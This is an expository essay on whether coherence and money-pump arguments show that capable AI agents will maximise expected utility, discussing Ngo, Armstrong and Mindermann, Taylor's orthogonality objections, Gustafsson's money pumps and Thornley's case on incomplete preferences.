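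A stopped clock maximises some utility function but has no goals, so maximising a utility function does not imply having goals in any ordinary sense. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, an essay by a critic of Shah, accepts this argument as technically sound but argues that Shah overlooks an important connection between satisfying the axioms and acting towards a goal.

The difficulty comes from applying the axioms to observed behavior, which they were not designed for. They are conditions on an agent's preferences at one moment, among mostly hypothetical lotteries. If someone says she prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, her preferences violate transitivity even if X, Y and Z are whole histories of the universe. But an observer who only watches her can never see her make all three choices, because only one history happens.

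Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines two ways of applying the axioms to observed behaviour, treating an outcome either as a snapshot of the world at an instant or as the world's entire history. Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are snapshots, the traveller has apparently wasted $150 getting back to where he started. If they are histories, he may prefer making the round trip to staying put.

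Requiring a utility function to be defined over snapshots of the world would exclude many goals that people have. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. You can't tell from a snapshot whether she succeeded, since the records from earlier years may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to him the case of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. The musician would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Rules such as "keep your promises" also depend on the past.

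Snapshots don't solve the problem, because the traveller comes back to San Francisco a little older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the trip, so he isn't in the same snapshot. An observer can call his trip pointless only by assuming that he doesn't care about these differences. Even if he did return to the same state, he might have changed his utility function on the way, which no axiom rules out. (Ngo accepts that a very capable agent would probably avoid changing it.) Ngo concludes that it would be better to talk about whether an agent is goal-directed, which is openly a matter of judgement, than to use formal coherence to predict behaviour. He has since added a note saying that he is no longer confident in his two definitions but stands by the broad argument.

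Gustafsson deals with the same problem by restricting which outcomes count as different. Under his rule, two outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. A person who pays for something she could have kept for free cannot defend her choice by saying that she values having paid unnecessarily, because he argues that it's irrational to care about that.

This rule works for Gustafsson, who wants to know what rational preferences are like, but it is less helpful for predicting what an intelligent machine will do. Bostrom's notion of intelligence allows for a brilliant planner who disregards any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Such a planner could also like round trips or paying unnecessary fees. Under the rule, his taste would be irrational, but that is no reason to think intelligence would remove it.

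A more practical restriction comes from how agents arise. If engineers train a machine by scoring it on where it ends up and penalizing each detour, the machine will tend to avoid going in circles. Its utility function over snapshots, or over groups of snapshots that share the features being scored, would then be informative. This conclusion depends on how the machine was trained and doesn't follow from the theorem.

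The triviality objection affects both sides of the dispute over orthogonality. If any history could count as an outcome, even a stopped clock would satisfy the VNM axioms, so Taylor's claim that agents with low intelligence tend to have preferences far from what the axioms require would be false of their behaviour. A defender who replied that every agent therefore has a utility function would be right but would gain nothing, because one can't write down the clock's function without first knowing what the clock does. For the dispute to have substance, outcomes have to be described in fairly coarse terms, such as the number of paperclips in existence, and somebody has to choose those terms.

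### Beliefs and values in the same behaviour

Even when everyone agrees on the outcomes, an agent's behaviour can fit more than one goal. Suppose two market traders, Ana and Ben, each have to choose between selling umbrellas, which pays off only if it rains, and selling ice cream, which pays off only if it stays dry. They differ both in how likely they think rain is and in how much they value a good day's umbrella sales:

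| | Chance of rain, dry | Umbrellas: utility if rain, dry | Ice cream: utility if rain, dry | Expected utility of umbrellas | Expected utility of ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/2, 1/2 | 4, 0 | 0, 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 2/3, 1/3 | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 4/3 | 1 |

Both will sell umbrellas. If Ben always values what happens in the rain half as much as Ana does, and what happens in the dry exactly as much, his expected utilities are always two thirds of hers, so they will rank every option in the same order. Ben thinks rain is more likely but cares less about what happens when it rains, and these differences cancel out.

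For any agent that maximises expected utility, we can construct another with different beliefs and values that makes the same choices. We do this by multiplying the probability of one state of the world by a positive number, dividing every utility in that state by the same number, and then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

New evidence doesn't help to tell the traders apart. Suppose they see a barometer reading that is twice as likely on wet days as on dry ones. If both update by Bayes' rule, Ana's probability of rain rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and Ben's from 2/3 to 4/5. Her expected utilities are now 8/3 for umbrellas and 1 for ice cream, and his are 8/5 and 3/5. Both still prefer umbrellas, and the ratio of the two utilities is 8/3 for each trader.

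This ambiguity arises when agents have to supply the probabilities themselves, as they usually do. It doesn't arise in von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting, where the lotteries come with known probabilities. Savage devised axioms for agents that must supply their own probabilities, and from these he derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities. Bossaerts and colleagues explain that three of the axioms separate beliefs from values. One requires that an agent that prefers one prize to another prefer it whatever state the world is in. Another requires that the agent's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize.

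These axioms give a unique answer only if a given prize is worth the same in every state. Suppose someone offers Ben $10 if it rains or $10 if it stays dry. He thinks rain is twice as likely, but he values money half as much when it rains, so he is indifferent. Savage's method would therefore assign him a probability of 1/2 for rain, which fits his choices but matches Ana's belief rather than his own, which is 2/3.

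Taylor uses this duality between beliefs and values to argue against orthogonality. More intelligent agents predict better, so beliefs are not orthogonal to intelligence. Because one can redescribe differences in values as differences in beliefs, she thinks values are unlikely to be orthogonal to intelligence either. One could even describe all agents as wanting to maximize the same quantity, U, and disagreeing only about what increases it. She notes that Yudkowsky makes a similar exchange in his thought experiment about aliens who pay for paperclips, where a belief about payment replaces a final desire.

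Taylor regards this argument as weaker than her argument from the VNM axioms, and it does seem to prove less than one might think. Skill at prediction is part of what Bostrom means by intelligence, which gives an observer a way to choose between the two descriptions. If it has rained on half of several thousand similar days, a good predictor will put the chance of rain close to 1/2. An observer who knows that the trader is a good predictor can then conclude that the umbrella sales are worth 4 to her, not 2. As agents become more intelligent, their beliefs about such matters become easier to guess, which makes their values easier to work out from their choices.

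The ambiguity remains where no evidence could settle the probabilities, such as those of events too far away for anyone ever to observe. Taylor anticipates that a defender of orthogonality could reply along these lines, saying that learning fixes one part of an agent's beliefs and leaves another free, and that values are orthogonal to intelligence in the same way as the free part. She doubts that beliefs divide like this. But the duality doesn't support her doubt, because it is a fact about how observers can describe an agent, and it holds whether or not the agent's beliefs have two such parts.

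### The goal of an inconsistent agent

Ana and Ben at least satisfy the axioms. When an agent breaks them, no utility function fits all its preferences, and the natural response is to treat some of its choices as mistakes and look for the goal behind the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that its behaviour cannot determine which choices those are. (The first of the two is the Stuart Armstrong who defended the orthogonality thesis.)

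One model divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. All the agent's biases and lapses belong to the planner. An observer who knows the entire policy, and so can predict everything the agent will do, then tries to infer the planner and the reward function from it.

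Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy. For example, a man who smokes every evening might want to be healthy but be weak-willed after dinner, want to smoke and be perfectly rational about it, or want nothing and smoke purely out of habit. All three explanations fit his behavior equally well.

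Scientists often face several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. They found that three silly explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner always produces the observed policy.
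- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and its planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these takes little more code than the policy itself. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function has to produce that policy.

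Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If you reverse every score in the reward function and make the planner treat high scores as low ones, the policy stays the same and the program becomes only slightly longer. The explanation that the smoker wants a short life and is very bad at getting one is therefore almost as simple as the explanation that he wants a long life and pursues it imperfectly.

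These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could always invent a language that gives the correct explanation a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation a sensible person would give is considerably more complex than the silly ones, but they offer this only as a conjecture. One of their reasons is that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a person's planner would have to include facts like this. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some participants in another study changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If the conjecture were false, a sensible explanation might be about as short as the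 silly ones, but simplicity still could not distinguish it from its reverse.

More observation doesn't help, since the observer already knows the whole policy. This makes the problem worse than the familiar ambiguities in inferring what someone wants. A utility function has no fixed scale or zero point, but changing either leaves the agent's choices the same. And if an agent is known to choose optimally, observing it in enough different environments will narrow down its reward function. When an agent's rationality is unknown, the observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what kinds of mistakes they make, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People apparently share many of these, because they often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes.

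A common assumption in machine learning is that people usually choose what is best for them and that their errors are random. This works tolerably well when the errors are random, but can lead to a confident wrong answer when they are not. If a man smokes every evening, the assumption implies that he wants to smoke, because random errors would not be so regular.

Cyclic preferences can be made consistent in more than one way, and the choice may be left to whoever repairs them. In the coffee drinker's case, at least one preference has to be reversed. If she gives up preferring three lumps to one, she will rank one lump first, then two, then three. If she gives up preferring one lump to two, the order is two, three, one, and if she gives up preferring two to three, it is three, one, two. Each repair reverses a single preference, so all three are equally close to her original preferences. She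 might have a further reason to choose one, for instance if she decides that her health matters more than her sweet tooth. Without such a reason, there may be no fact about how much sugar she really wants.

She may still prefer each of the three cups to no coffee, and go to some trouble to get one. In his defence of orthogonality, Armstrong informally defines having a goal as reaching similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and by that definition coffee is one of her goals. An agent can break the axioms in some of its choices and still have a recognisable goal, as long as its inconsistencies are small compared with what it is trying to achieve.

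Another approach is to give up looking for a single utility function. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* suggests that real intelligent systems have "values", meaning influences on their decisions that depend on the context. A man may care a lot about fairness when he divides a cake and hardly think about it when he haggles over a car. On this view he never had one fixed goal covering both situations, so he isn't failing to pursue it when he haggles. The essay labels its proposal low-confidence speculation. Its obvious weakness is that if values can vary with the context in any way, they can explain any behaviour, just as utility functions over whole histories can.

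### Goals inside the agent

An observer who can look inside an agent has more evidence than one who sees only its behaviour. An engineer can read the rule that the delivery program uses to score routes, and check whether its search keeps the routes with the highest scores or the lowest. The code rules out the reversed explanation, even though that explanation fits the program's behaviour.

A goal stored inside an agent can be consistent even when the agent's behaviour isn't. Suppose a version of the program has time to make only rough estimates of each route's length, and its rule is "the shorter the better". Errors in the estimates could lead it to choose route X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, although its rule could never rank the real lengths in a cycle. An observer who saw only its choices would find no utility function over the three routes, but the engineer would find the same goal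 in this version as in an excellent one.

Whether Taylor's objection succeeds depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a stored rule for making choices, a fairly unintelligent agent can have one, because the rule can be short and exact even if the agent plans poorly. If a goal is a consistent pattern of preferences among all the options the agent might face, the simple program doesn't have one, and Taylor is right that getting one would take more computing power. Bostrom's condition that a goal must be integrated with the agent's decision-making favours the defender of the orthogonality thesis. The program applies its rule in every choice it makes, whereas a thermostat with the works of Kant in its memory doesn't use them to make decisions.

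Taylor can reply that most agents aren't built like route planners. She points out that human brains don't seem to have separate components for beliefs and values, and that people acquire some of their values through language and reflection. A neural network trained on examples may not have a separate scoring rule either. An observer might find internal states that predict what the agent will do, but would still have to decide which are desires, which are beliefs and which are bad habits. If the observer judged those labels by how well they explained the agent's behaviour, all three explanations of the smoker would be possible again.

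## How a money pump works and which axioms it supports

A money pump is a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that breaking the VNM axioms is irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds only something close to a money pump for continuity.

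### The dean and the three contracts

The oldest example dates from 1955. A university offers a scholar a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious and pays only a little less. For the same reason, she prefers the full professorship to the associate one.

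The dean knows all this. He charges her $20 to swap her full professorship for the assistant professorship, another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to swap that for the full professorship she started with. She has lost $60, and the dean is ready to offer her the assistant professorship again.

The scholar prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate professorship (B), B to the assistant professorship (C), and C to A. The dean can exploit any cycle like this by taking something she would rather keep, whether or not it is money.

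In this story she treats each offer as if it were the last she would get. If she doesn't know what is coming, her loss may show only that the dean is better informed, and a better-informed person can cheat someone with consistent preferences too. For the argument to be about her preferences, she has to know all the offers in advance, but then she can escape the dean's scheme.

### Looking ahead

An agent that uses backward induction works out what it would do at the last choice, takes that as given when it considers the choice before, and so on back to the first. Suppose, for simplicity, that the dean charges only for the last swap. He will offer the scholar C in exchange for her A. If she accepts, he will offer B for C, and if she accepts that too, he will offer A for B plus $20. If she refuses any offer, the dealings end.

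She would accept the third offer, because she prefers A to B even after paying $20. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A minus $20, so she would refuse it and keep C, which she prefers. The first offer is then a choice between C and A, and she accepts it because she prefers C. She makes one free swap and leaves as an assistant professor, and the dean gets no money.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, got round this by making the exploiter persistent. Suppose the dean makes three offers in total, repeating any that the scholar refuses. She would accept the last offer, since he always offers something she prefers to what she has. If she has accepted the first offer and holds C, accepting the second leads to A minus $20 and refusing it leads to B, so she would accept. If she has refused the first offer and still holds A, accepting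 C the second time leads to B and refusing it leads to C, so she would again accept. At the start, accepting therefore leads to A minus $20 and refusing leads to B, so she accepts all three offers and pays $20 to end up back with A.

This version depends on what she would do after making a mistake. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would then blunder and end up with C. She would refuse it and end up with B. Accepting would then have been a mistake, so the blunder would follow an earlier mistake. She can be rational now without believing that she would still choose well after choosing badly.

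Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with what they call the Upfront Money Pump, in which the exploiter asks for money first. The scholar holds A, and the dean makes up to three offers:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A. If she pays, the dealings end.
2. If she refuses, he offers her B for A. If she accepts, the dealings end.
3. If she refuses again, he offers her C for A. The dealings end whatever she does.

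She could keep A for free by refusing all three offers. But she would accept the third, because she prefers C to A. So the second offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus $20 and B. She prefers A minus $20, so she pays $20 at once to keep a contract she already has.

Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the dealings, so the argument needs only the modest assumption that the scholar is rational, and trusts herself to be, at any point she can reach without making a mistake. Suppose it were rational to refuse both the first and the second offer. She would then trust herself to be rational at the third offer and expect to take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing B would not have been rational. If refusing the first offer is rational, she must therefore expect to take B at the second. Since she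 prefers A minus $20 to B, refusing the first offer isn't rational either.

With a longer series of offers, the dean could take more than a million dollars from her, if she would always pay one cent more for the contract she prefers. His last offer would be C for one cent, before that B for two cents, before that A for three cents, and so on back to a first offer of A for $1,000,000.02. She prefers each offer to the one that would follow it, so she would accept the first.

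Gustafsson accepts that the scholar's payment is rational given her preferences, since she knows she wouldn't manage to keep A for free. He criticises the preferences, which are why she can't rely on herself to keep A.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson assumes that the agent knows the offers, that its preferences stay the same throughout, and that it would pay some small amount to trade one thing for another it prefers. Without the last assumption, the scholar could escape by never paying for anything. An agent that cares only about whole coins might find even the smallest coin too much to pay, but an exploiter could charge it a small chance of losing a coin instead.

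He also assumes that the rational choice at any point in the decision tree depends only on what can still happen. When the dean offers C, the scholar's earlier refusal to pay him doesn't matter.

Another assumption limits how finely we may describe outcomes. The scholar might say she prefers A to B, but prefers B to "A, paid for when I could have kept it for free". Gustafsson's rule about which outcomes count as different blocks this defence, because he thinks it is irrational to care about having paid unnecessarily. But the rule allows some fine distinctions. The philosopher John Broome describes a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The man thinks staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. He can reasonably care about cowardice, so staying at home counts as two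 different outcomes, and his preferences only appear to form a cycle.

Gustafsson admits that such a rule departs from a purely formal decision theory, which places no limits on what an agent may want. The money pump therefore shows that the scholar is irrational only with an added claim about which things are worth caring about. Someone who thinks a rational agent could care about anything would reject that claim.

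The argument does not assume that such deans exist. According to Gustafsson, preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. But the pump must be possible, and some outcomes might not be able to occur in the order it requires.

Some critics say that money pumps prove too much, because an infinite series of offers seems able to exploit even an agent with faultless preferences. Suppose a stranger offers you a dollar, then another, and so on forever. Each offer seems worth accepting, but if you accept them all, you have to give back all the money and pay a fee. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require you to accept every offer, because if you expected to do that, you would see that accepting the first dollar leads to a loss and would refuse it. You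 can stop after any dollar, although you will then miss the next one, so he treats only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, and not the failure to take a sure gain.

### Near-cycles

Transitivity rules out more than cycles of strict preference. Suppose the scholar prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A. The dean can still pump her if he adds an offer. He first asks her to pay $20 to keep A, then offers B, then C with a $10 bonus, and finally C without the bonus.

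At the last offer, she might choose either C or A. C with a bonus is better than C and at least as good as A, so she would take C with the bonus at the third offer. If the bonus is small enough, she prefers B to C with the bonus, so she would take B at the second offer. She prefers A minus $20 to B, so she pays the $20 at the first offer. The argument assumes that adding $10 to one of two equally good options doesn't make it worse than the other. It also relies on completeness, since otherwise she might have no view on how C with the bonus compares with A.

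She might instead prefer A to B but be indifferent between B and C and between C and A. If even a tiny charge breaks a tie, she prefers B to C minus one cent, C minus one cent to A minus two cents, and A minus two cents to B. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump works on her.

### A pump for independence

Gustafsson's money pump for independence works on someone who prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-third chance of $3 million to a two-thirds chance of $1 million.

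She holds a ticket that depends on the roll of a die. If the die shows 5 or 6, she gets nothing. If it shows 1 to 4, she gets a coin flip for $3 million, so her overall chance of winning is one third. Before the roll, a dealer agrees not to offer her any trades if she pays $100. If she pays, she keeps the ticket. If she refuses, someone rolls the die. On a 5 or 6 she gets nothing, but on a 1 to 4 the dealer offers to swap her coin flip for a sure $1 million.

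She would accept that offer, because she prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million. Refusing to pay the $100 therefore gives her a two-thirds chance of $1 million. She prefers a one-third chance of $3 million, and we can suppose she prefers it strongly enough to pay $100 for it. So she pays the dealer not to make the offer. But she could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing both offers, which would have left her $100 better off however the die and the coin landed.

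The dealer can charge the woman only once for each ticket, because someone then rolls the die. *Money pumping*, a forum post on which violations allow which pumps, calls this a weak pump. A strong pump works on an agent with cyclic preferences that takes each offer as it comes. The agent ends up where it started, so an exploiter can immediately begin again. The woman may never hold such a ticket again, so violating independence could cost an agent much less than having cyclic preferences.

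The dealer's scheme works when mixing in a chance of nothing reverses her preference. Independence also forbids cases where the mixing leaves her indifferent. Suppose she prefers a sure $1 million to the coin flip, but is indifferent between a two-thirds chance of $1 million and a one-third chance of $3 million. If we reduce the $1 million slightly, she still prefers it to the coin flip, but she prefers the one-third chance of $3 million to a two-thirds chance of the reduced prize. The dealer can exploit this reversal. This step relies on transitivity, and the full argument for independence also needs completeness to rule out preferential gaps. If it is rational to have such gaps, the arguments for transitivity and independence are incomplete too.

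A better-known violation of independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who compared four lotteries:

| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, and lottery 4 to lottery 3. Defenders of these preferences say it is reasonable to value certainty, which only lottery 1 provides. Gustafsson describes a money pump for these preferences too. Suppose a man who has them is about to toss a coin that will give him lottery 3 if it lands heads and lottery 2 if it lands tails. After the toss, a dealer will offer to replace lottery 3 with lottery 4, or lottery 2 with lottery 1, for $2. The man would accept either offer.

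Before the toss, his overall chances are 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing, and they are the same if he makes the swap after the toss. He can therefore foresee paying $2 without changing his chances. If the dealer offers to stay away for $1, he will accept, although he could have refused every offer and paid nothing. The argument assumes that he would rather lose $1 than $2 when his chances of each prize are the same, and even people who strongly dislike risk should agree to that. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends the preferences that Allais described, accepts a stronger principle.

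### Why continuity is different

The man who refuses any risk of death for a second candy bar violates continuity. Suppose he will get two bars, but with a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying instead. A dealer offers to remove the risk for half a bar. He accepts, because one and a half bars are better than one, and he prefers one bar to two bars with any risk of death. He would give up the same half a bar if the risk were a trillion times smaller. The dealer can therefore gain half a bar while giving up as little as he likes.

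A scheme of this kind isn't a true money pump, though Gustafsson calls it "arbitrarily close to pure exploitation". The man could not have kept two bars free of risk without paying. He buys a little safety, which he wants and the dealer has to provide.

To show that the man is irrational, Gustafsson needs a further principle that forbids paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the odds. He admits that this may be less plausible than the ban on paying for what you could have kept. If death is infinitely worse than losing some candy, the man seems right to pay. Gustafsson replies that he should then be willing to pay any finite amount to reduce the risk by any amount, however tiny, which looks fanatical. But he concedes that an infinite difference in value may justify such behaviour.

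No money pump can show that an agent must satisfy continuity. An agent following a rule called stochastic leximin compares two options by their chances of the worst outcome, and considers better outcomes only to break ties. If the agent's preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive, the rule satisfies every axiom except continuity, and no exploiter can inflict a sure loss on the agent. An agent can therefore be safe from money pumps without having a utility function. For example, a robot that puts safety strictly before saving electricity has no reason to change its priorities just to avoid money pumps.

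### Sticking to a plan

The scholar could escape the Upfront Money Pump by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and sticking to that plan. She would keep both the full professorship and her $20. Philosophers call this strategy resolute choice, and Edward McClennen is one of its main defenders. Gustafsson asks how she would manage to refuse the third offer, since she prefers C to A.

She might refuse C while still preferring it, but Gustafsson thinks this would be irrational. Her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about, so if she prefers C overall, nothing she cares about justifies refusing it. She made her plan to avoid paying for A, but by the third offer the dean is no longer asking her to pay.

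She might change her preferences when she makes the plan and come to prefer A to C. This would save her $20, but her preferences would no longer be cyclic. Gustafsson counts this as a success for his argument against cyclic preferences.

She might also make herself unable to accept the later offers, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. The dean's scheme didn't include that option, but if we add it, we can also suppose that it costs more than the dean charges, in which case she will pay the dean.

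Finally, she might care enough about keeping to her plans, or about avoiding a money pump, to prefer refusing C. Gustafsson replies that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it once the reasons for making it no longer apply. He also considers it irrational to care about avoiding a money pump for its own sake, because the lost opportunity is already a sunk cost when she chooses.

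The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a less demanding defence. Under his rule, the scholar avoids, if she can, any choice that might lead to an outcome she wouldn't have picked from the full menu. She would never pick A minus $20 when plain A is available, so she refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction still applies to her. He also has a pump that works even if she follows the rule. Suppose the dean assigns her one of the three contracts by lot, with equal chances, and then offers to exchange it for the one she prefers to it if she pays $2. She will pay, whichever contract she draws, and will still have a one-third chance of ending up with each. If he offers to cancel the later swap for $1, she can either pay $1 now or expect to pay $2 later. She wouldn't have picked either outcome from the full menu, so Ahmed's rule excludes neither, and she pays the $1.

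Gustafsson's reply to the agent who refuses C depends on the claim that it is irrational to act against one's present preferences. Defenders of resolute choice deny this, and they can point out that a resolute scholar keeps her money while Gustafsson's loses it. His replies make a stronger case that cyclic preferences remain objectionable in a resolute agent than that no such agent could exist. An engineer could build a machine with cyclic preferences and a rule against paying for anything it has or has had, and the dean couldn't charge that machine for its own contract, even if its preferences were irrational.

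### From irrational to unlikely

Gustafsson argues that preferences that break the axioms are irrational, not that they are harmful or rare. He says his argument against cycles doesn't aim to show that acyclic preferences are useful. He isn't troubled by a finding that people don't let others pump them continuously, because people who revise their preferences in time seem to have learned the lesson of the argument. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz are more cautious and leave open whether being exploitable shows that an agent is irrational.

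Predicting that a capable machine will obey the axioms requires different premises. Riley Harris's summary of *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, lists three claims that would support such predictions: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict how agents that maximise expected utility will behave. Bales argues that all three are false.

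The way money pumps work gives some reasons to doubt that AI will always avoid exploitation. A machine loses money only if it meets someone who knows its preferences, controls the order of its offers and thinks the profit is worth the trouble. Competition between exploiters might reduce what each could charge, although Gustafsson notes that their victims would still lose money. If the losses are small, the machine may do better to accept them than to reorganise its preferences, much as Bostrom's agent may leave its beliefs slightly inconsistent if it never meets a bookmaker. But a machine that trades constantly with clever rivals could lose far more.

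An agent can also avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility, for example by having strict priorities or following a rule against buying back what it has already had. *Money pumping* warns that departing from expected utility is "bad for your wealth", but it accepts that an agent that looks ahead can act as if it obeyed independence when someone tries to pump it, even if it doesn't obey independence in general. Obeying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from a swindler who knows more than it does, so an agent that wants to keep its money may gain more from better information than from more consistent preferences.

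Taylor's claim that the threat of money pumps pushes very intelligent agents towards the axioms is a prediction about how agents will change. It could be false even if all of Gustafsson's arguments are sound, because it depends on how much such agents would lose to exploiters and whether making their preferences consistent is the easiest way to prevent those losses.

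## Whether agents with incomplete preferences can be exploited

An agent with a preferential gap between two options has no utility function, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence also assume completeness, the axiom that forbids such gaps. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argues that money pumps give us little reason to expect advanced machines to satisfy completeness.

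### Gaps and indifference

Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer either to the other. Thornley tests for a gap in her preferences by adding a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has a gap.

A single choice doesn't show whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has incomplete preferences over them. In either case, an agent who has to pick will pick something, perhaps by tossing a coin. The fact that agents always choose something is therefore no reason to think their preferences are complete.

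A sceptic might say that she has no gap and slightly prefers the album without noticing it, by more than a dollar's worth. In that case, there should be an exact sum that, added to the egg, would make her switch. If she has a gap, she has no preference over a range of sums. The range may have an end, since a million dollars would probably persuade her to take the egg. Thornley accepts that people's gaps are often like this but says that a gap could persist however much money is added.

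### The pump for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. The woman has the egg and a dollar. A dealer offers her the album in exchange for both. She has no preference, so she might accept. He then offers to return the egg, but not the dollar, in exchange for the album. She again has no preference and might accept. She would then have the egg but would have lost her dollar to the dealer, although she knew about both offers in advance and could have refused them.

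This pump is non-forcing, meaning that her preferences allow her to lose the dollar but don't require it. The scholar with cyclic preferences strictly preferred the losing option at each step. The woman with the egg can refuse either offer without acting against any preference, and refusing either one keeps her from ending up with less than she could have had. But if she decided each time by tossing a coin, she would lose her dollar in one case out of four, and a dealer who came back every day could repeatedly profit from her.

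Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option if she has already turned down one she strictly prefers to it. Once she has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, she refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so refusing doesn't leave her with something she likes less.

He also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to a choice between B and C. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if B were worse than A, so that the policy forbade B, and C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would be worse than A too. The agent would have seen that both later options were worse than A, and would have taken A. The same reasoning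 works for longer series of choices.

An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming could give up A and then find only worse options. Thornley blames such losses on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences. That is a good defense of the agent's rationality, but it is less useful for judging how a machine will fare among strangers whose offers it can't foresee.

### The missing theorem

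For about fifteen years before Thornley's essay, writers on AI safety had referred to "coherence theorems" that supposedly showed that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found none that showed this.

The VNM theorem connects four axioms with a utility function. Neither it nor Savage's theorem involves losses. "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only the agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to linking avoidable losses with a failure to maximise expected utility. According to the theorem, a policy for choosing actions in response to observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive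 probability. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms with losses. Thornley objects that they need substantive assumptions, which could be false, so their conclusions aren't theorems. His claim is narrower than his title may suggest. In the comments under the essay, he accepts that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well get something very close to an expected utility maximiser, but he denies that money pumps make it likely that a powerful agent of another kind will later become one.

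### Cycles and transitivity

A critic in the comments tried to supply the missing theorem by adding two money pumps to the complete class theorem. The first was the usual pump against cyclic preferences. The second targeted an agent that can't compare two goods, by swapping them in whichever direction helped the critic exploit it. Thornley answered that his own policy defeats the second pump, and that the first establishes only acyclicity, the absence of cycles of strict preference. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C has acyclic preferences that aren't transitive.

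Other commenters also tried to money-pump this agent. If it is indifferent between A and C, a small bonus will persuade it to go back from A to C, much as in the dean's scheme for near-cycles. Thornley agreed that this rules out one kind of intransitivity. But if the agent has a preferential gap between A and C, the bonus may not be enough to make it switch.

Another pump starts by letting the agent choose between A and C. Because of the gap in its preferences between them, it will sometimes choose C. It then pays a penny to trade up to B and another to trade up to A, so it has paid two cents for something it could have had for free. Thornley replied that an agent that looks ahead will see that choosing C leads to A minus two cents, and will take A. The commenter then changed the example to charge one cent for taking A at the start. The agent would pay, although it might have chosen C if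 A and C had been the only options and both had been free, so it is in effect paying to have fewer options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent doesn't end up with anything worse than another available option, since A is no longer available for free.

He also conceded that the two-cent pump seems to work on an agent that doesn't know what trades are coming, and that he had become less confident that advanced AI would know. So there may be some reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences. This concession doesn't apply to completeness, which was his main concern.

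The critic also compared agents with gaps in their preferences to rocks, which nobody can exploit because they don't want anything. Thornley replied that we could describe a rock as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. An agent with gaps can have as many strict preferences as we like and be very good at satisfying them.

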